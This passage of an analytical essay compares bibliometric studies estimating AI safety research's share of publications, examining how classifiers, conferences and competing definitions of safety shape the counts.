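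People often quote the figure to answer that narrower question. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, citing the Almanac and an earlier CSET study. They used this to argue that society invests far too little in safety, and called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper is mainly about extreme risks from advanced systems, and the share of publications on those risks must be smaller still, which strengthens their point about neglect. But the share of articles doesn't measure the share of spending, since a company can spend a great deal on safety work that produces few papers.

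Semafor noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. This might also make a reader suspicious of a low figure, since a low figure helps the case for more funding. But ETO chose a broad definition, which made the figure higher than a frontier definition would have.

Articles published only in Chinese are missing from both the safety count and the AI total. ETO's models process only English text, and ETO has lost access to some Chinese sources that earlier versions of its corpus covered. Including these articles could raise or lower the worldwide share, depending on what fraction of them are about safety. Work that companies never publish is also missing, and ETO acknowledges that it cannot tell how much there is.

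Other researchers can at least re-examine the articles ETO did count. The full corpus is closed because it contains licensed data, but since April 2024 ETO has released its labels for works in OpenAlex, which anyone can download. Someone who prefers a frontier definition could apply a stricter rule to the articles labelled as safety research. They would still lack the fifth or so of safety articles that the classifier missed, and anything the AI model had excluded earlier.

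## Safety's share of papers at the main AI conferences

ETO's estimate covers the whole world, but it is a six-year average based on an uncertain total number of papers. Two 2026 studies covered only conferences, where the exact number of papers is known, so safety's share can be calculated for each year. Both used a language model to read every title and abstract.

### Every paper at three conferences

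BlueDot funded one count, which appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two online forums popular with people who worry about risks from AI. It covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model from a Chinese company, sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety (described as "frontier & misalignment"); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and rated how central safety was to the paper.

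| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS would probably not change the 8.3% much.

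The reported 25-fold rise depends heavily on the count of nine safety papers in 2019. If the model missed five others that year, the rise would be 16-fold. A more cautious summary is that safety's share rose from almost nothing to about one paper in twelve.

A constant rate of false positives can't explain this rise. The model selected only 0.3% of the 2019 papers, so false positives made up at most 0.3% of that year's papers. They could account for much of the later growth only if they became far more common, for instance if the model misclassified ordinary chatbot research as safety research. The authors published the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can look for such errors, but they gave no estimate of precision or recall. They also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models did this badly. Their count therefore includes some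 papers with only a loose connection to realistic dangers.

### Ten conferences, sorted twice

Silva covered the same three conferences from 2020 to 2025 and added seven more: AAAI, a general AI conference; ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which cover language processing; and FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which cover ethics and society. The three ethics conferences supplied only 2.5% of the 69,290 papers.

For the first stage, Silva gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash definitions of the four classes and rules for borderline cases. Under these rules, interpretability research that gives general insight into how models reason counts as safety, even in toy models, while research on explaining decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics. Extracting training data from a language model counts as safety, but methods for protecting privacy during training count as ethics.

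The first stage kept 8,374 papers as ethics or safety. A later version of the same model then classified that concern as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model could also flag papers that seemed to be in the wrong class, but Silva did not act on these flags, so a safety paper that the first stage had put under ethics stayed there.

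A second model from a different family, Gemma 4, checked samples of these labels. It agreed with DeepSeek much more on screening (a kappa of 0.89) than on centrality (0.46). One of the authors then judged the papers on which the models disagreed. In 30 disagreements over screening, the author sided with DeepSeek 12 times and found that it had wrongly kept a paper the other 18 times. In 34 disagreements over centrality, the author sided with DeepSeek 29 times. This gives some reassurance about the centrality labels, but only one person judged them, and that person did not check cases where the models agreed and could both have been wrong.

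Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%), so safety overtook ethics in 2025 by 69 papers. A slightly stricter centrality test could reverse that lead. Without the three ethics conferences, the lead is much larger, at 1,255 papers to 836. It would be larger still if ethics were defined to exclude privacy, which is the subject of almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML.

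The centrality test has a large effect on the growth rate. Silva reports that the share of papers passing the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, and takes this as evidence that the trend is real. It is good evidence for a large rise, but not for the thirteenfold rise Silva reports. If the gap was a steady 1.5 points, the first-stage share rose only fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%. The final series is probably more accurate, because all the first-stage errors Silva found were papers wrongly kept. But the difference between fourfold and thirteenfold comes almost entirely from the centrality label, on which the two models agreed least.

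### How far the two studies confirm each other

The two sets of shares are very close. Silva does not give separate figures for 2021 and 2022, but subtracting the other years from the total leaves 126 safety papers for those two years combined.

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 papers, 0.7% | 34 papers, 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 papers, 0.8% | 126 papers, 0.7% |
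| 2023 | 101 papers, 1.5% | 160 papers, 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 papers, 4.2% | 580 papers, 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 papers, 6.1% | 1,282 papers, 6.4% |

The agreement between Silva's study and the BlueDot study is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two largely sorted the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva's corpus. Both studies also used DeepSeek models. Their four classes are nearly the same, and both use the phrase "frontier & misalignment" in the name of the safety class. All 17 safety topics in the BlueDot study also appear among Silva's 19.

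The close wording suggests that the schemes have a common origin, but neither publication mentions the other, and Silva attributes the safety topics to research agendas from the AI company Anthropic and from an international group that met in Singapore. The numbers of accepted papers don't show whether the schemes are connected. For the three shared conferences, they match exactly in 2020, 2022 and 2023, as they would if both teams had used the official lists, but the BlueDot total for 2021 is 298 papers higher.

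The two studies' shared definition matters more than their shared model. When Gemma sorted Silva's sample into the four classes, it agreed with DeepSeek on 95% of papers, after weighting to match the corpus, and would have kept 12.5% of all papers as ethics or safety instead of DeepSeek's 12.1%. A different model following the same instructions would therefore probably have produced similar shares. The two studies show that this definition gives stable results, but a different definition could give quite different ones.

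*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes another large reading project, which used Anthropic's Claude models instead of DeepSeek and did not use these classes. The author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those that seemed to be about safety. The resulting database has nearly 4,000 entries. It can't be used to test the conference shares because it has no matching total of AI papers, and the author suspects that it misses more of the work from 2020 and 2021 than from later years.

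The studies also seem to have counted different papers in the early years. In the BlueDot study, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But in Silva's data for 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers were about understanding models, and at most six were about robustness, defences, training or evaluation. The extra conferences may explain part of this difference. Two teams can also arrive at nearly the same small share while disagreeing about which papers to count, and only a paper-by-paper comparison would show how often they disagreed.

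### What the safety papers are about

Most conference research on safety concerns a few topics. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and alignment training means training it to behave as people intend. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check directly. Control covers safeguards meant to hold even if a model acts to defeat them.

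| Main topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
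| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's study and 60% in the other. Much of the difference comes from how the models separated red-teaming from adversarial robustness. Together, these two topics account for 25% of the papers in each study.

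Silva points out that little of the research is directly about catastrophe. Scheming, dangerous-capability tests, control and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%, although such risks are central to the public case for AI safety. The BlueDot study has 101 papers on these topics, or 4.3%, but it includes 2026, when these newer topics may have been more common. Silva also classified 91 papers under a separate topic, tests of harm and trustworthiness, and some of these may have fallen under dangerous capabilities in the BlueDot study.

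Even 4.3% is small, but it counts papers by main topic, which may not reflect why someone wrote them. A researcher may work on interpretability hoping to catch a scheming model, or red-team a model to see whether it will help someone make a weapon. Neither study counted workshops, preprints or blog posts. These topics are therefore rare in the main conference programmes, but the field as a whole may give them more attention.

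The number of safety papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, rose slightly in Silva's data, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared, but only its share fell, from 17.6% to 0.6%, as the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, even though their combined annual output rose from 19 papers to over 400. Research on attacking, constraining or testing models grew faster, from six papers to roughly 770, and its share rose from 18% to 60%.

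### Harm to people and the argument about race

Silva made these counts to test an argument about whose suffering the field takes seriously. It draws on the Black studies theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. Silva argues that the prevailing definition of AI safety does something similar by treating some harms as catastrophes and harm to Black people as bias.

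Silva made three predictions from this and named the results that would contradict them. The first was that research on racial harm would not spread through the mainstream conferences as safety research grew there. The second was that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models, with little evidence from people or from systems in use. The third was that authors would describe racial harm as bias, even when a safety measure had caused it. Silva found that all three predictions held.

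Only 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts (77.8%). The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. Almost 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, while about 1% study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Among ethics papers, about 10% study people, about 5% use evidence from deployed systems and about 5% audit a system.

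Eight safety abstracts mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Across both classes, Silva found 254 papers that focus substantially on race, of which only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others study safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English, but still present the problem as one of ethics.

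The definitions may produce part of these results. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so we would expect most ethics abstracts to mention such harms. The instructions for recording harm also excluded catastrophic risk on its own and generic references to "harmful content". An abstract about preventing an AI-assisted pandemic could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people.

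The mix of topics explains less of the gap. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 22% for red-teaming and 26% for tests of harm and trustworthiness. But leaving out interpretability would raise the safety figure only from 11% to about 16%, still far below 78%.

The definitions probably affect the results about race more. Research on social bias in language models was classed as ethics unless its authors treated it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Most papers about racism in chatbots would therefore have been excluded from the safety class before Silva searched that class for mentions of race. Silva acknowledges that the result is "partly true by construction" and offers three further measures as independent of the class labels: whether safety papers mention race at all, which vocabulary each abstract uses, and where race-focused papers appear.

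These measures depend to different degrees on how the papers were classified. The count of race mentions within the safety class depends on which papers were put there. The most telling case is the group of 91 papers on tests of harm and trustworthiness. Its definition explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, yet none of the papers gives race a substantial role. The vocabulary measure covers all 254 papers regardless of class, but the model was told each paper's class before it judged the vocabulary, and any abstract about racial harm is likely to contain words such as "bias" and "discrimination".

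Where a paper was published is the cleanest measure, because it doesn't require deciding whether the paper is about safety or ethics. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 race-focused papers (55%), but only about a third of all ethics papers. The four machine-learning conferences, which supplied over three-quarters of the corpus and published most of the safety research, published just 30 of the race-focused papers. This is good evidence that research on racial harm and research on safety reach different audiences, but it doesn't show who is responsible. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences may reject papers on racial harm, or their authors may prefer the readers at FAccT.

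The counts don't show whether racial harm should be a safety topic. Someone could consider this harm grave and still want a separate name for research on losing control of AI systems. Silva warns against reading the findings as an argument for absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

In both studies, safety's share rose from 1.5% to about 4% in a single year. Silva notes that this fits accounts dating the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023. Research also takes months to finish and review, so much of the work begun after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have reached conferences in 2024.

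A change in where researchers publish could have raised safety's share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS without any new safety research. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that language researchers increased the share of their papers they send to general machine-learning conferences from about 4% to 31% by 2025. But Silva's corpus also includes the main language conferences, so a paper that moved from ACL to NeurIPS would have stayed in the same total. Safety's share jumped almost as much in that corpus, which suggests that relocation explains little of the increase.

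The arrival of chatbots as a research subject explains more. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched the keywords of 80,814 papers from ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer-vision conference CVPR. They found fewer than 340 papers a year on language models up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The share of papers at those conferences that were on language models rose from 7.8% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) puts the share at around 20% for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML by 2024, so the keywords may have missed some papers.

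Safety's share of papers in Silva's study grew from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. If it had only kept pace with research on language models, it would have reached about 3.6%. This comparison is rough, because the figures for safety and language models come from different sets of conferences and not all safety papers are about language models. But it suggests that the mix of research shifted toward safety, beyond what the growth of language model research would explain.

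*LLLMs* (2025) used a Llama model to sort papers from ACL and arXiv, and found that research on the limitations of language models grew faster than language-model research as a whole. At ACL, the share of language-model papers about limitations rose sharply to nearly 38% in early 2024 before settling at around 35%. Limitations are a wider category than safety, but the study found a similar trend using a different model and different definitions.

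Some of the research is new because its subject is new, such as work on jailbreaking chatbots. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithms inside a neural network, also grew from a very small base. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers with that label in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Most of that growth came a year too late to explain the jump.

Relabelling is harder to rule out, because one form of it is built into Silva's definitions. Silva counts attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research, and attacks on language models and agents as safety research. A researcher who fooled image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would have moved into the safety class without really changing fields. The rule is defensible, since a chatbot that can be tricked into helping with a weapon is more dangerous than a program that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. But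 it means that part of the measured growth comes from researchers changing which systems they attack.

Relabelling can also reduce the count. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, began largely as safety research and then became a standard way to build chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 arXiv papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the growth to the method no longer being a safety topic. Silva counted 398 papers on alignment training over six years, which suggests that the model left much of this work out of the safety class. A more inclusive rule would probably have produced a steeper rise.

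Stanford HAI counts papers by keyword, so its figures don't depend on a language model's judgement. Its count of "security and safety" papers also rose sharply, nearly doubling between 2023 and 2024. But as a share of all papers at the same six conferences, using Silva's totals, the increase was only from 3.2% to 4.4%. The share was 4.3% in 2022 and 4.0% in 2025, so the 2024 rise looks more like a recovery from a low 2023 than the start of a boom.

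The keywords may have missed newer research. They also cover a lot of older work on security, which the frontier definition leaves out, and Stanford HAI counts explainability as a separate topic. If the keyword series is roughly right, though, frontier safety research grew rapidly while the broader category's share of papers barely rose. One would expect this if many of the new papers came from researchers who already worked on attacks and defences and had turned to language models.

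## How the definition of safety research changes the count

Whether AI safety research appears to be growing rapidly depends on how a study defines safety. ETO, Roytburg and Miller, and Silva each published a definition detailed enough to compare with the others.

### Three definitions

ETO defines AI safety research as research on getting AI systems to "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Bias falls under this definition because of how ETO interprets "intended". Unless there is evidence otherwise, its labellers assume that developers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A lender presumably doesn't want its credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally, so ETO treats such discrimination as a malfunction and research on preventing it as safety research. Robustness, explainability and alignment with human values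 also count.

ETO leaves out most policy research, reasoning that it deals with developers' incentives and not directly with how to build or deploy safer systems. It also leaves out research agendas and studies of safety research itself, so no bibliometric study of the field would qualify. ETO counts work on side effects only if they follow directly from what a system does, which would exclude an article about whether AI might eventually destabilise governments.

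Roytburg and Miller defined safety research for their language model as work on the technical problems of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, including interpretability, value alignment and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system or shut it down). According to Silva, this definition follows the broad "ML safety" agenda that Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published in 2021. Roytburg and Miller classed bias, privacy and AI governance as ethics. Unlike ETO, which was counting a single field, they had to put bias on one side or the other because they wanted to measure the distance between safety and ethics.

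Silva used the frontier definition, which covers research on protecting highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva put research on the robustness of narrow models, and most research on explaining their outputs, in a separate reliability class. Silva wanted to criticise what AI companies' safety frameworks leave out, and so chose a definition that resembles theirs. The companies' definitions vary, though. Silva notes that Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and that Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use.

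### Six papers under three definitions

The table applies the published rules to six invented papers.

| Invented paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that alters photographs to fool an image classifier | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give advice on weapons | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| An audit of gender bias in software that ranks job applicants | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
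| A method that shows which inputs most affected a model's prediction | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| A proof about when an idealised agent has an incentive to resist shutdown | Doubtful | Safety | Safety |
| A proposed law requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a frontier model's release | Probably not safety | Probably ethics | Safety |

Only the jailbreak paper counts as safety research under all three definitions. ETO's definition and Roytburg and Miller's each clearly include four of the six papers, but not the same four.

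The last two rows need some judgement. ETO lists alignment and the control of AI systems among its topics, but says that abstract contributions are less likely to qualify and that labellers should reject a paper if its relevance is unclear. A proof about idealised agents could fail on either ground. Roytburg and Miller list AI governance under ethics but the avoidance of catastrophic risks under safety, so their model might have put the proposed law in either class. Silva has a safety topic for policy and governance, and an ethics topic for regulation and standards.

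Small changes to a paper can also move it from one category to another. Under Silva's rules for borderline cases, the fourth paper would count as safety research if it gave general insight into models, and as ethics if it explained to an applicant why their loan was refused.

A study's written definition is also only part of how it selects papers. Under Roytburg and Miller's definition, the attack on photographs is safety research, but their keyword list contains neither plain "robustness" nor "adversarial example", so an ordinary abstract about such an attack might never reach their language model.

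### What happened to 4,317 real papers

To check how far the two conference studies agreed, Silva looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers in the newer corpus. Of the 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered, 4,317 (79.3%) matched by title, venue and year. The rows below are Roytburg and Miller's categories, and the percentages show where Silva's first stage put the same papers.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
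|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree about ethics papers but not about safety papers. Silva's first stage put only about 514 (27%) of the 1,882 safety papers in the safety class, although it was supposed to keep a paper when in doubt. The second stage removed papers where safety was a side issue. If it removed the usual proportion, only about 19% of the 1,882 would have remained.

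The 31% in the reliability class are there because Silva deliberately defined safety to exclude robustness and explanation. The 32.1% in general machine learning are harder to interpret. Silva says these papers use safety words in another sense, such as in conservative reinforcement learning, where a system learning by trial and error stays close to what it already knows. But safe exploration was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller's filters probably included some of these papers by mistake, but others are safety research by the standards of 2016.

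Most of the disagreement is over papers from machine-learning conferences. Silva's first stage kept about 96% of the matched papers from FAccT and AIES as either ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. Classifying a NeurIPS paper depends entirely on the definition, because the venue doesn't settle the question as it mostly does at an ethics conference.

Most of the papers that Silva's first stage classified as safety are also missing from Roytburg and Miller's collection. Of these 3,172 papers, only about 680 appear among the matched papers. Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which may account for another 700. Others may be among the papers that failed to match, but that still leaves well over a thousand that their keywords or language model did not select. When a safety abstract described a harm, the words Silva's model recorded most often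 were "harmful", "attacks", "safety", "alignment", "opaque", "outputs", "adversarial" and "jailbreak". None of these words is on Roytburg and Miller's safety list by itself, although the list includes "jailbreaking" and "AI safety".

Yet safety papers made up almost the same share of both studies' corpora. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 "pure" safety papers out of 102,329, or 2.8%, and Silva counted 2,182 out of 69,290, or 3.1%. A paper was "pure" if it passed the language model's filter and matched only safety keywords, so a paper that the model accepted as ethics could still count as pure safety if its only keyword was "validation". The broad definition didn't produce a larger share than the narrow one, largely because the keyword search discarded many papers that the broad definition would have included.

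The corpora differ too. Roytburg and Miller covered twelve venues and included workshops, demonstrations and tutorials that appeared in the proceedings. They also covered the European language-processing conference EACL, the "Findings" volumes for papers outside the main programmes of language-processing conferences, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Silva took only main-track papers from ten conferences and included none of those three venues. Language-processing papers make up 51% of Roytburg and Miller's corpus and 21% of Silva's.

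Leaving out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025 matters because safety's share was highest that year. If Silva had also left them out, the frontier share would have been roughly 2.7% instead of 3.1%. The totals would still have been close and would still have consisted mostly of different papers.

### Why the published shares differ

Published estimates of safety's share range from under 1%, in a study of citation clusters, to about 12%, in *Brainrot* and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Much of the variation among the estimates in the table below comes from the years each one covers.

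| Study | Definition | Corpus | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2025 edition | Broad, with bias | AI articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| ETO, current edition | Broad, with bias | AI articles worldwide | 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier | Three conferences | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, without bias | Twelve venues | 2020–2025, in part | 2.8% |
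| Silva | Frontier | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Silva | Frontier | Ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier | Two conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |

Silva's 3.1% and 6.4% come from the same papers under the same definition. The first is an average over six years, and the second covers only 2025, when 59% of the safety papers appeared. The 8.3% in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* is higher mainly because it covers the following year. The same study found 6.1% for 2025.

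From 2019 to 2024, the years in ETO's current edition, safety's share of AI research was larger in ETO's worldwide estimate than at the leading conferences. ETO's figures imply about 3%, while the conference study found 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%. Comparing ETO's 2% with 8.3% makes safety look four times as common at the conferences as in AI research generally because the 2% figure ends in 2023, just before the jump.

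Two other differences in that comparison partly offset each other. ETO's definition is broader, which raises its share, but its corpus contains much applied research, which probably lowers it. According to ETO, about 10% of English-language AI research applies AI to medicine, and a paper on finding tumours in scans is unlikely to be about safety. In Stanford's keyword count, "responsible AI", another broad category, has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019. This suggests that a broad definition gives a much higher share at conferences than worldwide, though the comparison is loose because Stanford's category includes privacy, which ETO mostly leaves out.

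The effect of definition is easiest to see where the year and venues are similar. For leading conferences in 2025, *Brainrot* put the share of safety research at 12%, while Silva put it at 6.4%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also arrived at about 12%, but for different reasons. It placed 1,178 of 9,439 papers in a broad category, "safety and reliability", and its total excluded most AI research because it covered only generative AI papers from a small group of leading institutions.

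Nobody has yet applied all these definitions to one corpus, which would show how much each choice affects the count. Silva's labels could partly fill this gap. If Silva releases them as intended, anyone who prefers a broader definition could add the reliability class to the safety class and recalculate each year's share.

### The case for a narrow definition

Calling research "safety" suggests that it makes AI safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that a lot of supposed safety progress doesn't meet this standard, because it comes from models becoming more capable overall. They call presenting such gains as advances in safety "safetywashing". Silva cites their paper as a reason not to count general improvements in reliability as safety research.

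They tested the idea on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers. First they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

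Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The table gives some of the results, scored so that higher always means safer. The last column shows how research on each topic would usually be classified under Silva's rules.

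| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability | Silva's class |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used in scalable-oversight experiments (QuALITY) | 89% | Safety |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | Reliability |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% | Safety |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% | Ethics |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks (GCG) | −28% | Safety |
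| Resisting altered images (PGD) | −42% | Reliability |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% | Safety |

These results support a stricter definition, but not the frontier definition in particular. Silva's safety class excludes bias and altered images, even though benchmarks for those topics measure something other than general capability. It includes scalable oversight and alignment training, whose benchmarks mostly track capability. These two topics account for 511 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, or 23%.

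Those 511 papers aren't necessarily safetywashing. The correlations show why scores differ between models. If a researcher uses QuALITY to compare two ways of supervising the same model, the model's general ability is constant and a better score could reflect better supervision. Ren and colleagues recognise that this controls for capability, but say researchers often stop doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on a version of a bias test as a safety result when the text in that version supplies the answer. Scores on that version had a 77% correlation with capability.

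Their criterion would be difficult to use for counting papers, partly because a paper's status can change. They suggest that one test of adversarial robustness may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now mostly measures overall performance, so a paper from 2019 might have qualified when it appeared but not today. The criterion also can't be applied from an abstract alone. Ren and colleagues list three sources of safetywashing: work gets the label because a well-known safety team produced it, because companies want to look responsible, or because researchers want grants. A program that classifies papers by their abstracts relies on the author's description, and a bibliography built from the output of safety organisations could include work of the first kind.

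Another argument for a narrow count comes from a commenter on the forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, who wrote that alignment needs focused attention and that research with other aims will probably do little for its core problems. The commenter guessed that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had done about 70% of the field's work, weighted by value. Someone who takes this view could accept ETO's count of articles and still think the field is much smaller.

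Motives are hard to infer from a paper, however. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained in a forum post that the broad 2021 agenda deliberately said little about existential risk because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. The post presents many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, which is compatible with the broad agenda because a definition of safety research can cover many topics and still require each project to improve safety more than it improves capability.

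### The case for a broad definition

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue against treating safety research as mainly an effort to prevent human extinction. They think this view drives away researchers with other motives, leads the public to believe that safety matters only in extreme scenarios, and makes people who doubt those scenarios resist safety measures generally.

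They supported the argument with a systematic review. On 1 November 2023 they completed a search of Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a term for some stage of a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the titles and abstracts, and then the full texts, they kept 383. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

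They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The second largest dealt with the lack of monitoring, which includes research on explaining opaque models. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains the theoretical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers on existential risk. A later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete techniques.

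The review is good evidence that many researchers who give safety as a reason for their work study ordinary failures in existing systems. It is weaker evidence about how the field's effort is divided, because the search affected the result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so noise and outliers unsurprisingly came first. One group of frequent terms in the abstracts included support vector machines and random forests, older methods similar to those that filled the Zagreb study's results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out forum posts and most preprints, where research on existential risk is more common, a limitation they acknowledge.

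For their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) expanded their earlier collection with papers, including preprints, from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They kept the same exclusion criteria but extended the period to July 2025, and the safety collection grew to 1,780 papers. The first study described safety research as addressing "immediate and practical concerns". The second described it as mainly taking an "anticipatory approach" to risks from AI capabilities, while ethics dealt with tangible harm. Some of this difference could reflect real change in the field, since much research on language models appeared between the two searches. But adding the safety labs' papers would have moved the description in the same direction even if the field had not changed.

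In the second study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined ethics research as everything published at FAccT and AIES. Under that rule, a paper about losing control of an AI system counts as ethics if it appeared at AIES.

The practical case for a broad definition doesn't depend on these counts. Kasirzadeh argues that legislators can write rules about failures they can observe without first settling whether superintelligence is likely, and that people who disagree about extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Some object that present-day fixes won't work on a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, as aircraft inspection did over decades of learning from failures. That analogy is weakest for the risks that most worry advocates of the frontier definition, because nobody could learn from a failure that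 killed everyone.

Kasirzadeh also grants that talk of extinction can attract money and attention, but argues that it does harm if it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI policy. Counts of papers don't measure funding or public opinion, so they can't show whether either has happened.

### How old and how large the field appears

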